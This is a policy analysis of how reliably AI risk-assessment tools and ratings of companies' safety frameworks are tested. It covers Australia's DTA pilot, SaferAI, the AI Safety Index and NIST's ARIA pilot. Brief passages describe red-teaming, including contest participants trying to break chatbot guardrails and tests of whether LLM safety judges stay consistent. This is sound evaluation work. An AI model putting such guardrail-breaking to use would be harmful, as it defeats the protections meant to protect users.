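The DTA studied how officials completed the form and did not evaluate the content of their assessments. That was a reasonable aim for an early draft, but the pilot therefore provides evidence about usability and very little about reliability or validity.

Even the evidence on usability is incomplete. None of the 14 longer assessments was fully completed, and none included a completed legal review. Only a few went to an internal governance body. Most of the feedback on these steps therefore came from people who had read them but not carried them out. The draft also required a new assessment when a project changed significantly, but no project changed that much during the pilot.

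The DTA warns that rating risk after mitigation makes "subjective or inconsistent ratings" more likely. This is plausible, but the report doesn't measure how closely officials agree when they assess the same project. Measuring that would have required a round of independent scoring.

The DTA also suspects that some projects got the wrong rating. Few higher-risk projects appeared in the pilot, which it says may be because many agencies were cautious about AI and still exploring simple uses, and few had AI systems in operation. But it says officials may also have missed some AI risks and rated riskier projects Low, so those projects never went through the longer assessment. As with the Canadian tool, a project that wrongly gets the lowest rating skips the scrutiny that might reveal the error. Some agencies shared their completed forms, so a second group of officials could have re-rated those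 projects as a check.

This uncertainty affects one of the DTA's conclusions. The pilot was partly meant to help decide whether the government needed a central body to oversee high-risk AI projects. The DTA found no strong evidence for one, since agencies had reported only two High ratings, but said the question might be worth revisiting if riskier projects became more common. If officials were missing risks, there may already have been more such projects than the ratings showed.

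### What changed in the revised tool

The DTA published the revised tool on 1 December 2025. It has 12 sections. An assessment with only Low ratings now ends at section 4, which records the outcome of the risk ratings in section 3. The table compares the two versions of the risk assessment. It is based mainly on the draft's guidance, also called *3. Threshold assessment*, and the DTA's *3. Inherent risk assessment*.

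| Part of the risk assessment | Draft, 2024 | Revised tool, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that officials rate | Risk after existing and planned controls | Inherent risk, with only standard controls in place |
| Number of risks | Nine | Eight |
| Likelihood levels | Defined in the guidance | Defined in the tool |
| Consequence levels | Described for each risk | Nearly the same descriptions for the remaining eight |
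| Risk matrix | Yes | Yes |
| Overall rating | None in section 3 | The highest of the eight ratings |
| Uncertainty or disagreement | Choose the higher rating | Choose the higher rating |
| Changes allowed to reach Low | Scope, function or risk controls | Scope or function |

The switch to inherent risk is the most important change. In the housing example, both officials put the chance of discrimination at 20% before the new checks, which is Medium on the draft's matrix, so both would now go on to the full assessment. In Section 12, they would then describe the safeguards and rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They might still disagree about how well the checks will work, but that disagreement would no longer decide whether the project gets a full assessment. For the same reason, it makes sense that officials can no longer reach a Low rating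 by adding controls.

Officials could still disagree under the new definition, because inherent risk takes into account "existing baseline or standard controls". If housing staff already check some rankings by hand, one official might count this as a standard control and another might not, so their ratings could differ for much the same reason as before.

Using the highest rating as the overall rating makes a limited difference, because a single Medium or High rating already triggered the longer assessment in the draft. It matters for projects with a High rating, since government policy now requires extra steps for them, including review by a governance body. An official who rates a single risk High instead of Medium can therefore subject the whole project to those steps.

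The revised tool no longer has officials separately rate the risk of AI influencing decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment, though section 1 does ask about administrative decisions. In the draft, the description of this risk overlapped with the one for general harm, and some of the wording was identical. On the invented housing form, the item about how much weight the ranking had in the decision was one of the two that the officials disagreed on most.

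Participants had complained that the ratings were too subjective, but the descriptions of consequences barely changed. In the DTA's *Risk consequence guidance table*, as in the draft, a Moderate effect on access to services involves "many compromises" and a Major effect involves "extensive compromises", so officials still have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

After the pilot, the DTA considered adding examples of Low, Medium and High projects, and a checklist of features that would automatically raise a project above Low. The section on rating risks in the DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) includes neither. The guidance identifies areas that need particular care, such as recruitment, health and law enforcement, but says projects in them are not automatically high-risk. It also tells officials to consider system failure and misuse,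 which the draft's instructions for rating risk did not mention. Section 1 now has a space for officials to list the experts they consulted, which section 1 of the draft lacked.

Rating risk before adding new safeguards will probably send more projects to the full assessment, which nobody finished in the pilot. The revised legal section may be easier to complete because agencies state whether they have sought or obtained legal advice, much as the email had suggested. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to require the assessment for AI projects covered by government policy, including those that could cause more than insignificant harm or materially influence administrative decisions.

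The DTA's introduction to the revised tool cites only one test, the 2024 pilot, which used the earlier draft. The pilot therefore can't show whether the changes made ratings more consistent. To find out, the DTA would need two groups of officials to rate the same projects, one group using each version, so that nobody's first rating influenced their second.

### An earlier pilot in the EU

The EU had run a larger pilot five years earlier. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group of 52 people set up by the European Commission, published ethics guidelines that included a list of questions for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. The Commission piloted the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

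The High-Level Expert Group on AI's final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), drew on 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies and two public questionnaires, one for technical people and one for non-technical people. Participants also shared examples of good practice through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum.

The feedback identified problems with the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and practices. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes its changes on *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a website about the final version. The group shortened the list, removed overlaps between questions, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and let users skip questions depending on their earlier answers.

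Unlike the DTA, the group deliberately cut adjectives and other qualifiers that people could interpret differently, but some vague wording remained. For example, one question is whether people are "adequately made aware" that a decision came from an algorithm, and a company and its customers could easily disagree about what is adequate.

Neither the Australian report nor the group's summary of the EU pilot includes figures on agreement between assessors. Such figures would be harder to produce for the EU list, because organisations can choose the questions that seem relevant and add their own, so two people assessing the same system might answer different questions.

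## How well tested are the ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks?

Several groups have graded the safety policies of leading AI companies, and their rankings look broadly similar. But outsiders can't tell how closely two people using the same grading scheme would agree, because the graders either decided on scores together or didn't publish their individual scores.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers how the company evaluates risks and makes decisions about development and deployment. The first companies published frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI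 Safety Policies* (2025).

Laws now refer to AI companies' safety frameworks, so it matters more that they are graded well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also supply one. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, New York has such requirements too. A framework that promises action only "as appropriate" is hard to violate, so a useful grade has to distinguish firm promises from loose ones.

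Three instruments show the main approaches. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, proposed a rubric in 2024. SaferAI, a French nonprofit specialising in risk management, published the ratings by Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard twice a year, most recently the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | GovAI rubric | SaferAI ratings | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
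|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | 7 criteria | 65 criteria | 6 domains, covering 37 indicators |
| Who scores | Nobody in the original paper | One researcher per criterion, then two reviewers | A panel of seven experts |
| Agreement between scorers | No scores to compare | No figure reported | Individual grades are confidential |
| How companies can add facts | Depends on the method chosen | No route described | A survey, which five of nine companies answered |

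### The GovAI rubric and Delphi studies

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders could check. The rubric also includes 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete.

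The paper suggests three ways to apply the rubric: a survey of experts, an audit or a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately over several rounds. Suppose 12 experts each grade a framework's credibility and write down their reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone the spread of grades and the reasons, without names, and each expert grades the framework again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the grades stop changing. Because the responses are anonymous, a famous professor is less likely to sway the group, and experts can change their minds more easily.

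A Delphi study would suit safety frameworks because graders often miss things in long documents. If one expert gives an F because they overlooked an appendix, they will learn about it from another expert's reasons. But the last round is a poor measure of reliability. If grades range from B to F in the first round and all end at C, a good argument might have persuaded the experts, or they might have drifted towards the middle. Only the first round shows how closely experts agree when they work alone, so a published study should report that round too.

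Stelling and colleagues note that the GovAI paper did not apply its rubric to any framework. The paper therefore provides a rubric that others could test, but no evidence of how it performs.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI's instrument is far more detailed, with 65 criteria under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (mostly with safeguards) and governance. Applying it to 12 companies produces 780 scores. For each score, Stelling and colleagues quote the company's framework, explain their reasoning and suggest improvements. In their latest revision, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

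The scale has seven points: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 25% means it gives limited information, 50% means "moderately addressed with adequate information", and 75% means "well addressed with substantial detail". The points are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought people could make finer distinctions there, such as between no mention and a bare mention, than in the middle.

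The first criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature. A scorer looks for five: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; AI that automates AI research; and loss of control over AI. The scorer also checks whether the company breaks loss of control into parts and explains how it chose its list. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 75%; Anthropic, xAI and Magic got 50%; Cohere got 10%; and every other company got 25%. The checklist doesn't specify how many of the five risks a framework must cover to earn 50% or 75%.

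That judgement can affect the ranking. The criterion is worth 5% of the total score, because it counts for half of a group that makes up 40% of its dimension, and the dimension is a quarter of the total. If another scorer had put Anthropic one step lower, at 25%, its total would have fallen by 1.25 points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only about one point, so the change would have been enough to erase or reverse that lead.

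According to the first version of the paper, from December 2025, one researcher scored the three dimensions on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. No second researcher scored any dimension independently. Instead, two colleagues reviewed the scores and the reasons for them, and the team revised them "until disagreements were minimal". This probably caught mistakes. But a reviewer who has already seen a score of 50% and the reasons for it is less likely to choose 25% than someone scoring independently, so the lack of remaining disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

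A different person scored governance, which also complicates one of the paper's findings. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice of any of the 12 on each criterion would score 75% for governance and between 39% and 54% for the other dimensions. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, whereas ways of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A more generous governance scorer could produce the same pattern. The median score for governance is 20%, in line with the other three dimensions (16% to 21%), so the scorer was probably not lenient overall, but may still have been more generous to the best examples.

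The instrument's great strength is that SaferAI publishes enough detail for anyone to check the work. For instance, Anthropic's three scores for its plans to guard against loss of control are 25%, 10% and 10%. With the stated weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, they should combine to 16%, but the table gives 14%. The published figures for all 12 companies fit a first weight of 33% rather than 40%, so someone probably entered the wrong number. The error changes Anthropic's total by less than a tenth of a point, but nobody could have found it from the totals alone.

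A proper reliability test would also be unusually easy to run, because scorers need only 12 public documents and no interviews. Three outside risk managers could each score four of the documents on all 65 criteria without seeing SaferAI's scores, producing 780 new scores to compare with the originals. Many of the scores are 0%, so the researchers should also report agreement without the cases that every scorer marked 0%.

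### What changed between SaferAI's versions

SaferAI has changed its method once and its scores several times. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes an earlier system that graded companies out of 5 based on everything they had published, including research papers and the model cards that accompany new releases. SaferAI later restricted itself to the frameworks, partly because the wider evidence could favour large companies, which publish more. It released its first ratings on the 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Ratings from the two systems are therefore not comparable, even for the same company.

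Only 21 of the 780 scores in the paper's tables changed between the first version, from December 2025, and the latest revision.

| | December 2025 version | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total (Anthropic) | 35% | 34% |
| Lowest total (Cohere) | 8% | 8% |
| Median total | 18.5% | 18% |
| Total from combining all best practices | 52% | 54% |
| Risk analysis: OpenAI | 25% | 28% |
| Risk analysis: Meta | 30% | 27% |
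| Risk analysis: Google DeepMind | 18% | 21% |

OpenAI has replaced Meta at the top for risk analysis, and the revision does not explain why. The combined figure rose from 52% to 54%, but this did not require companies to do anything new. In the first version, the best-practice score for risk analysis was 30%, the same as Meta's own score, as if no other company did better on any criterion in that dimension. The revision corrects it to 39%. Because risk analysis is one of four equally weighted dimensions, the nine-point correction adds a little over two points to the total, which accounts for the whole increase.

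The text of the first version also named Amazon as the leader on risk treatment, with 41%, but in the revision Anthropic has 41% and Amazon has 23%. Amazon's total is 18% in both versions and few scores changed, so the original sentence was probably a mistake rather than a different judgement.

Stelling and colleagues do explain some other changes, which followed new editions of two frameworks. In August 2025 xAI dropped a promise to have outside experts test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind removed some measurable thresholds, such as AI research progressing at twice its 2020–2024 pace. Each change lowered the company's scores on particular criteria. But those reductions seem to have happened before December 2025. For example, the revision lists Google DeepMind's score for defining acceptable risk among those that fell, and that score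 is 10% in both versions.

This kind of explanation is valuable because a rating can fall either when the company changes its policy or when the scorer changes their mind. SaferAI documents policy changes well. A short list of the 21 rescored items, with reasons, would cover the scorers' changes of mind and show which criteria the team finds hard to score consistently.

One score is already out of date. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that SaferAI had graded, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fall short. The revised paper mentions the new framework but still gives Anthropic the 50% that the old promise earned on the criterion about pausing.

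### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute rates companies using a panel rather than a single scorer. For the Summer 2026 edition of its ratings, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. They graded each company in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks, and justified their grades in writing. The institute then averaged the grades.

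This design has two advantages over SaferAI's. All the experts work from the same evidence with the same cut-off date, and averaging seven people's grades reduces noise. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. On the US grade scale, seven Cs average 2.0, and so do three As, a C and three Fs. A company might reasonably ignore such a divided panel, but seven matching grades would be hard to dismiss. Confidentiality may help experts grade frankly, but the institute could publish the range for each domain without attaching names.

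Each expert also decides how much weight to give each indicator. The current harms domain covers four benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking, military use and two other matters. One expert might base the grade mainly on the benchmarks and another on military contracts. Their grades could differ even if they agreed on every fact, and readers could not tell why from the average. Stelling and colleagues may have had such panels in mind when they criticised assessments that "rely heavily on undocumented judgment calls". However, the index publishes its evidence, so outsiders can at least see what the experts saw.

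Averages near a grade boundary need care. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in Summer 2026, which the scorecard marks with a downward arrow. Its new score is 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.3. If all seven experts graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. Anthropic, at 2.66, is about as close to a B-, and xAI, at 0.65, narrowly missed a D- and got an F. The institute publishes the scores beside the letters, and they are a better guide to change than the arrows.

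The content of the index has also grown. The Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) already had six domains and an independent panel. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in the index as it stood in 2025; the December 2025 edition had 35, and the Summer 2026 edition has 37. The two newest indicators cover how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use of their AI. Both are among the nine indicators in the current harms domain.

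The institute says it keeps indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. But the new indicators could lower a company's grade even if its behaviour hadn't changed. For example, the panel criticised Anthropic's military work under an indicator that did not exist six months earlier. A reader could remove two criteria from SaferAI's ratings and recalculate the total, but can't do the same here because the experts grade whole domains, not individual indicators. When a domain gains an indicator, the institute could ask its panel for a second grade based only on the old indicators.

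Companies can supply facts by answering a survey of 34 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of new models and safety practices. The five companies that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest overall grades. Safer companies may be more willing to answer because they have less to hide. But answering could also raise a grade directly, because it fills gaps in the evidence and because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company engages with the survey. xAI did not answer in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute could test whether answering affects grades by giving some experts the evidence without the survey answers and comparing their grades with those of the other experts.

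Anthropic and the index's panel openly disagree about the company's new framework. The panel recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat from pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Stelling and colleagues treat the same revision as a good example of a company explaining itself in public. The three positions differ on whether a grader should reward a strict promise, a candid explanation for dropping it, or neither, but they don't conflict on the facts.

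### Do the two sets of ratings agree?

SaferAI and the index have five companies in common.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Index overall, December 2025 | Index overall, Summer 2026 | Index, safety frameworks only, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| xAI | 17% | D | F | D |

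In December 2025, Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second on both instruments. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta followed in that order on the index, while SaferAI ranked Meta above the other two. The two rankings matched on the order of eight of the ten pairs of companies. Two random rankings of five companies would match on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that the instruments measure something in common.

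The evidence is weaker still because the instruments are not independent. Stelling and colleagues explain that the index has used SaferAI's ratings as part of the evidence for its safety frameworks domain. In the Summer 2026 edition, that domain's four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. If SaferAI misread a framework, the panel could easily have repeated the mistake.

The raters seem to share some detailed judgements. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Meta for basing its thresholds on outcomes but said it set the trigger for action too high. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta their highest mark for describing the catastrophes it wants to prevent, but also objected that its trigger requires a model to "uniquely enable" one. Experts reading the same document might well notice the same features, or the panel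 might have learned about them from SaferAI. A cleaner comparison would need a panel that had not seen SaferAI's work.

Disagreements are also hard to interpret. The overall index covers current harms, whistleblowing and much else that SaferAI does not rate, so Meta's lower rank in December 2025 does not mean that the panel thought less of its framework. On frameworks alone, the Summer 2026 panel placed Google DeepMind just above Meta, while SaferAI placed it just below. These gaps, a third of a grade from the panel and two percentage points from SaferAI, could easily be noise.

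The instruments differ much more on how good the frameworks are. SaferAI gives Anthropic's about a third of the available marks, while the index gives the framework that replaced it a B-. An earlier comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, scored companies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government, and the highest score was 82%. SaferAI's scores are low because its standard borrows from nuclear power and aviation. One criterion requires a company to state the probability and severity of the harm it will accept, and all 12 companies score 0% on it. The ratings can therefore help someone compare frameworks, but "34%" and "B-" mean little to a reader who doesn't know the standard used.

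### Grading a document and grading conduct

SaferAI's ratings assess what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues say so clearly, but the scale in their first version describes a 90% score as one where "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". This is confusing because a scorer who reads only the framework can't see any implementation.

A company can do less than its safety framework promises. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, though its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI gives xAI's later framework 75% for reporting its risks to the public. Google DeepMind, on the other hand, may do more than its framework describes. An earlier edition named three internal safety councils, and the next mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The company's score for advice and challenge fell, but the councils may still meet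 as often as before.

Companies with less advanced models may also find it easier to promise more. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. G42, which had SaferAI's help in writing its framework, came third overall. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but acknowledge that a company can more easily publish ambitious commitments when it is under little pressure to carry them out.

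The AI Safety Index covers some of companies' conduct. Its risk assessment domain concerns the tests companies have run on their current models, regardless of what their frameworks say. Its Summer 2026 panel concluded that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial behaviour, so stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

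Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded conduct more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the promises that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards into a rubric, and scored what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about keeping them. Scores ranged from 13% to 83%. OpenAI scored highest, while SaferAI gave OpenAI's safety framework 33%. The gap shows how much a company's rating depends on which promises the rater checks. Because the two rubrics set different standards, it doesn't show that OpenAI's conduct is better than its written framework.

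Even that study covers only what companies disclose, so a company that secures its models well but keeps the details private gets no credit, though there can be good reasons for keeping them private. Assessing such a company would take someone with access to its internal records. Two of the frameworks include an outside check. G42 promises an annual external audit of its compliance, and Anthropic, in the version of its framework that SaferAI graded, promises an outside review roughly once a year. Anthropic limits its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would establish whether the company followed its own steps, but not whether those steps kept the risk low.

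## Can testers make an instrument give a wrong score?

Testers can make an instrument give a wrong score by choosing cases that expose a weak question or rule. With some instruments, this can work even when every answer on the form is correct. This is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Red-teamers in AI usually try to get a model to produce something harmful, but with a scoring tool they try to get a misleading rating, such as Low for a dangerous system.

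Red-teaming can find errors that agreement studies miss, such as a faulty formula that gives every official the same wrong rating. One example is enough to prove that the fault exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes some red-teaming of AI models as a type of "existence proof" that produces useful examples without measuring anything. By the same logic, a successful attack doesn't show how many ordinary cases an instrument gets wrong.

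### Five ways to attack a form

Testers rarely know a case's correct score, but they often know how the score should move when the case changes. Software engineers call a check of that expected change a metamorphic test. *A Metamorphic Artificial Age Score Decision-Support Prototype* (2026) applies such tests to a score for the health of drone propellers. Nobody knows the exact score a flight log should get, but the score should not get worse when every warning sign improves. The table applies metamorphic tests to the invented housing form and adds a test that changes who fills it in.

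| Test | What the testers do | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | Replace the supplier's name with a famous one | The total moves |
| One worse fact | Remove applicants' right to appeal | The total falls |
| Threshold | Write two nearly identical files that should total 13 and 14 | Officials put them in the wrong bands, or the rules don't settle the band |
| Missing fact | Take out the page about medical records | The total falls |
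| Interested party | Have the supplier fill in the form, then an independent official | The supplier's totals are consistently lower |

Officials' scores vary a little anyway, so the city should decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models give consistent probabilities, shows that the choice of limit can affect the results. It allows an error of 0.05, and the ranking of its 21 models barely changes at any limit from 0.03 to 0.1, but at 0.2 one model rises 15 places. The city should also give the two versions of a file to different officials, because anyone who sees both will notice what changed.

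Similar checks work when the assessor is an AI model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests models that judge whether content is safe. Rewording that keeps the meaning should not change a verdict, and a stricter or looser threshold should make verdicts stricter or looser to match. A model can be accurate on one fixed rubric and still fail both checks.

On a form that only adds up its items, the total can't fall when one item rises and the rest stay the same. A score can move in the wrong direction, however, when an answer changes how the case is scored. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) found this problem in the Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK introduced in 2018 to match livers with patients. The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, so a change in cancer status can move predicted survival in the wrong direction. In a simulation, this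 happened under at least one of three sets of assumptions for 12% of patients aged 40 to 59, and the rate varied considerably with age. An AI questionnaire that opens or skips sections depending on earlier answers could have the same fault.

Cases near a threshold test the rules as well as the assessors. A project with 43 of the Canadian tool's 169 risk points scores 25.4%, but Level I ends at 25% and Level II starts at 26%. Software can settle the level by rounding, but someone checking it by hand would need to know that. Assessors who know the threshold may also adjust a total to get the level they prefer. Aviv and colleagues reduced this risk in the AIVSS test by working out the bands themselves. The city could print the bands on only half its forms and check whether those forms produce an unusual number of 13s.

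Testers can remove a fact to check whether an instrument gives a lower risk score when officials know less, as the Canadian tool's risk questions do. The Australian rule that officials choose the higher rating when unsure prevents this, but it may send harmless projects to a long assessment. The rule also works only if officials know that something is missing, and some in the Australian pilot may not have known.

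American defence contractors show why it helps to have someone independent repeat an interested party's assessment. They score their own compliance with a set of security requirements, with a maximum score of 110. The Defense Department's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020), places the least confidence in these self-assessments, more in a review of documents, and most in a check where assessors observe the contractor directly. In a survey of 302 contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share who were extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that reported a positive score while an assessment in its own records gave −142. The contractor later paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

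A supplier may know of safeguards that an independent official has not seen, so a gap between their scores does not prove dishonesty. To separate bias from better information, testers should give both assessors the same evidence and ask them to explain their scores.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

Some errors remain even if every assessor is honest, well informed and correct. Suppose a five-by-five risk matrix divides probability into steps of 20 percentage points and loss into steps of $1 million. It numbers the steps on each scale from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers to get a score.

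| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.21 (step 2) | 0.19 (step 1) |
| Loss | $1.1 million (step 2) | $2.9 million (step 3) |
| Matrix score | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Expected loss (probability × loss) | $0.231 million | $0.551 million |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is 2.4 times as large. The two probabilities are almost equal, but they fall on either side of the boundary between two categories, so A gets twice as many points for probability. B would cause a loss 2.6 times as large as A's but gets only 1.5 times as many points for it. A's cell covers expected losses from $0.2 million to $0.8 million, and B's covers anything up to $0.6 million. Because those ranges overlap, the scores can't show which hazard is worse. A city that cares most about avoiding large losses would have even more reason to put B first.

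Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such errors are a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They also give very different risks the same rating. In the matrix above, a 1% chance of losing $4.1 million and a 19% chance of losing $4.9 million both score 5, though the second expected loss is about 23 times larger. An organisation that divides its safety budget by rating will therefore misallocate some of it. Cox adds that people have to interpret the categories, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

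Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the likelier hazards tend to be the less severe ones. For example, a simpler matrix might rate a hazard Low if its probability is below 50% and its loss is below $500,000, and Medium if only one of those is true. Suppose each hazard's probability and its loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is then Low, with an expected loss of $140,000, while a 10% chance of losing $650,000 is Medium, with an expected loss of $65,000. Every Low hazard has an expected loss above $125,000 and no Medium hazard does, so the matrix gets every comparison between Low and Medium backwards, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

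Real hazards don't follow such an exact pattern, but a milder version is plausible for AI systems that make small mistakes often and cause disasters rarely. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, points out that the chance of a ranking error depends on how probability and impact are related.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels that each cover a tenfold range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. These levels separate a 1-in-100,000 risk from a 19% risk, which the 20-point steps would put together, though two risks in the same level can still differ almost tenfold. Testers can also check whether any Low cell in the grid shares an edge with a High cell, since two almost identical risks can then get opposite ratings.

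Many practitioners accept these criticisms and use matrices anyway. Talbot (2018) lists Cox's objections but finds matrices very effective for presenting data and getting timely results in a guided workshop. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is much more critical but acknowledges their appeal when there is little or no data. JPT's *Risk management*, which reviews 30 oil-industry papers that recommend matrices, says some flaws can be fixed. The flaws it discusses include centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale.

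This defence is convincing for discussion and rough triage, where a group mainly needs to separate nuisances from disasters. It is much weaker when a cell automatically determines what happens next, as on the Australian form, where a set of Low ratings ends the assessment. For risks near that line, officials could write down the probability and loss they have in mind and multiply them. The result would be rough, but it would avoid the rounding errors that the matrix adds to their estimates.

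### Averaging harms or taking the highest

An instrument that rates several harms also needs a rule for combining them, and the choice can reverse a ranking.

| System | Ratings for four harms, from 0 to 4 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe harm | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Four moderate harms | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four severe harms | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging makes the system with one severe harm look the safest. It can also fail the test of one worse fact, because adding a harm can lower the score. A tool with two harms rated 4 has an average of 4. If an official then discovers a third harm, rated 1, the average falls to 3, even though the tool is now known to be more harmful. A supplier could exploit this by listing trivial harms. A fixed list of harms prevents this, but low ratings for irrelevant harms would still pull the average down.

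Taking the highest rating prevents mild harms from hiding a severe one, but it ignores the other ratings, so it can't distinguish one severe harm from four. It also turns random error into bias. Suppose every harm should be rated 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and assessors' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three ratings will be about 5.8 on average, and the highest of ten about 6.5, so a longer form can make the same system look riskier.

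Weighted averages have the same problem as simple ones. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* combines three kinds of failure into one weighted score. That score can't improve when one result gets worse and the others stay the same, but a gain on one test can still offset a loss on another. The paper's claim that nobody can game the score by trading one kind of failure off against another is therefore too strong.

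### What the ARIA pilot revealed about its own scoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mixed the two rules in a 2024 pilot called ARIA. As Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three tasks. The tasks were to discuss a TV series without spoilers, to plan meals around a user's diet, and to give travel advice (a task called Pathfinder). Each application went through scripted prompts (model testing), deliberate attacks (red-teaming) and ordinary use (field testing).

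The red-teamers came from a public contest. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. The published instructions (NIST, 2025) told them to break the applications' guardrails, for example by getting the travel adviser to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could fail by releasing forbidden content or withholding permitted content, so it could not do well by refusing everything.

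After each task, red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Trained annotators then judged the conversations separately. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out the annotation process. Annotators had to pass a quality test, and nobody told them which kind of testing a conversation came from, although attacks are often easy to recognise. They were to settle disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they couldn't agree, the plan was to record their different answers instead of taking a majority vote. In the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations.

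NIST's scoring tool, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), combines the annotators' and testers' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It averages the answers within each of the three kinds of testing, then takes the highest result. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents scores for three applications, based on 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. The last row, which is not part of CoRIx, shows the average of the three results.

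| | Pathfinder | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
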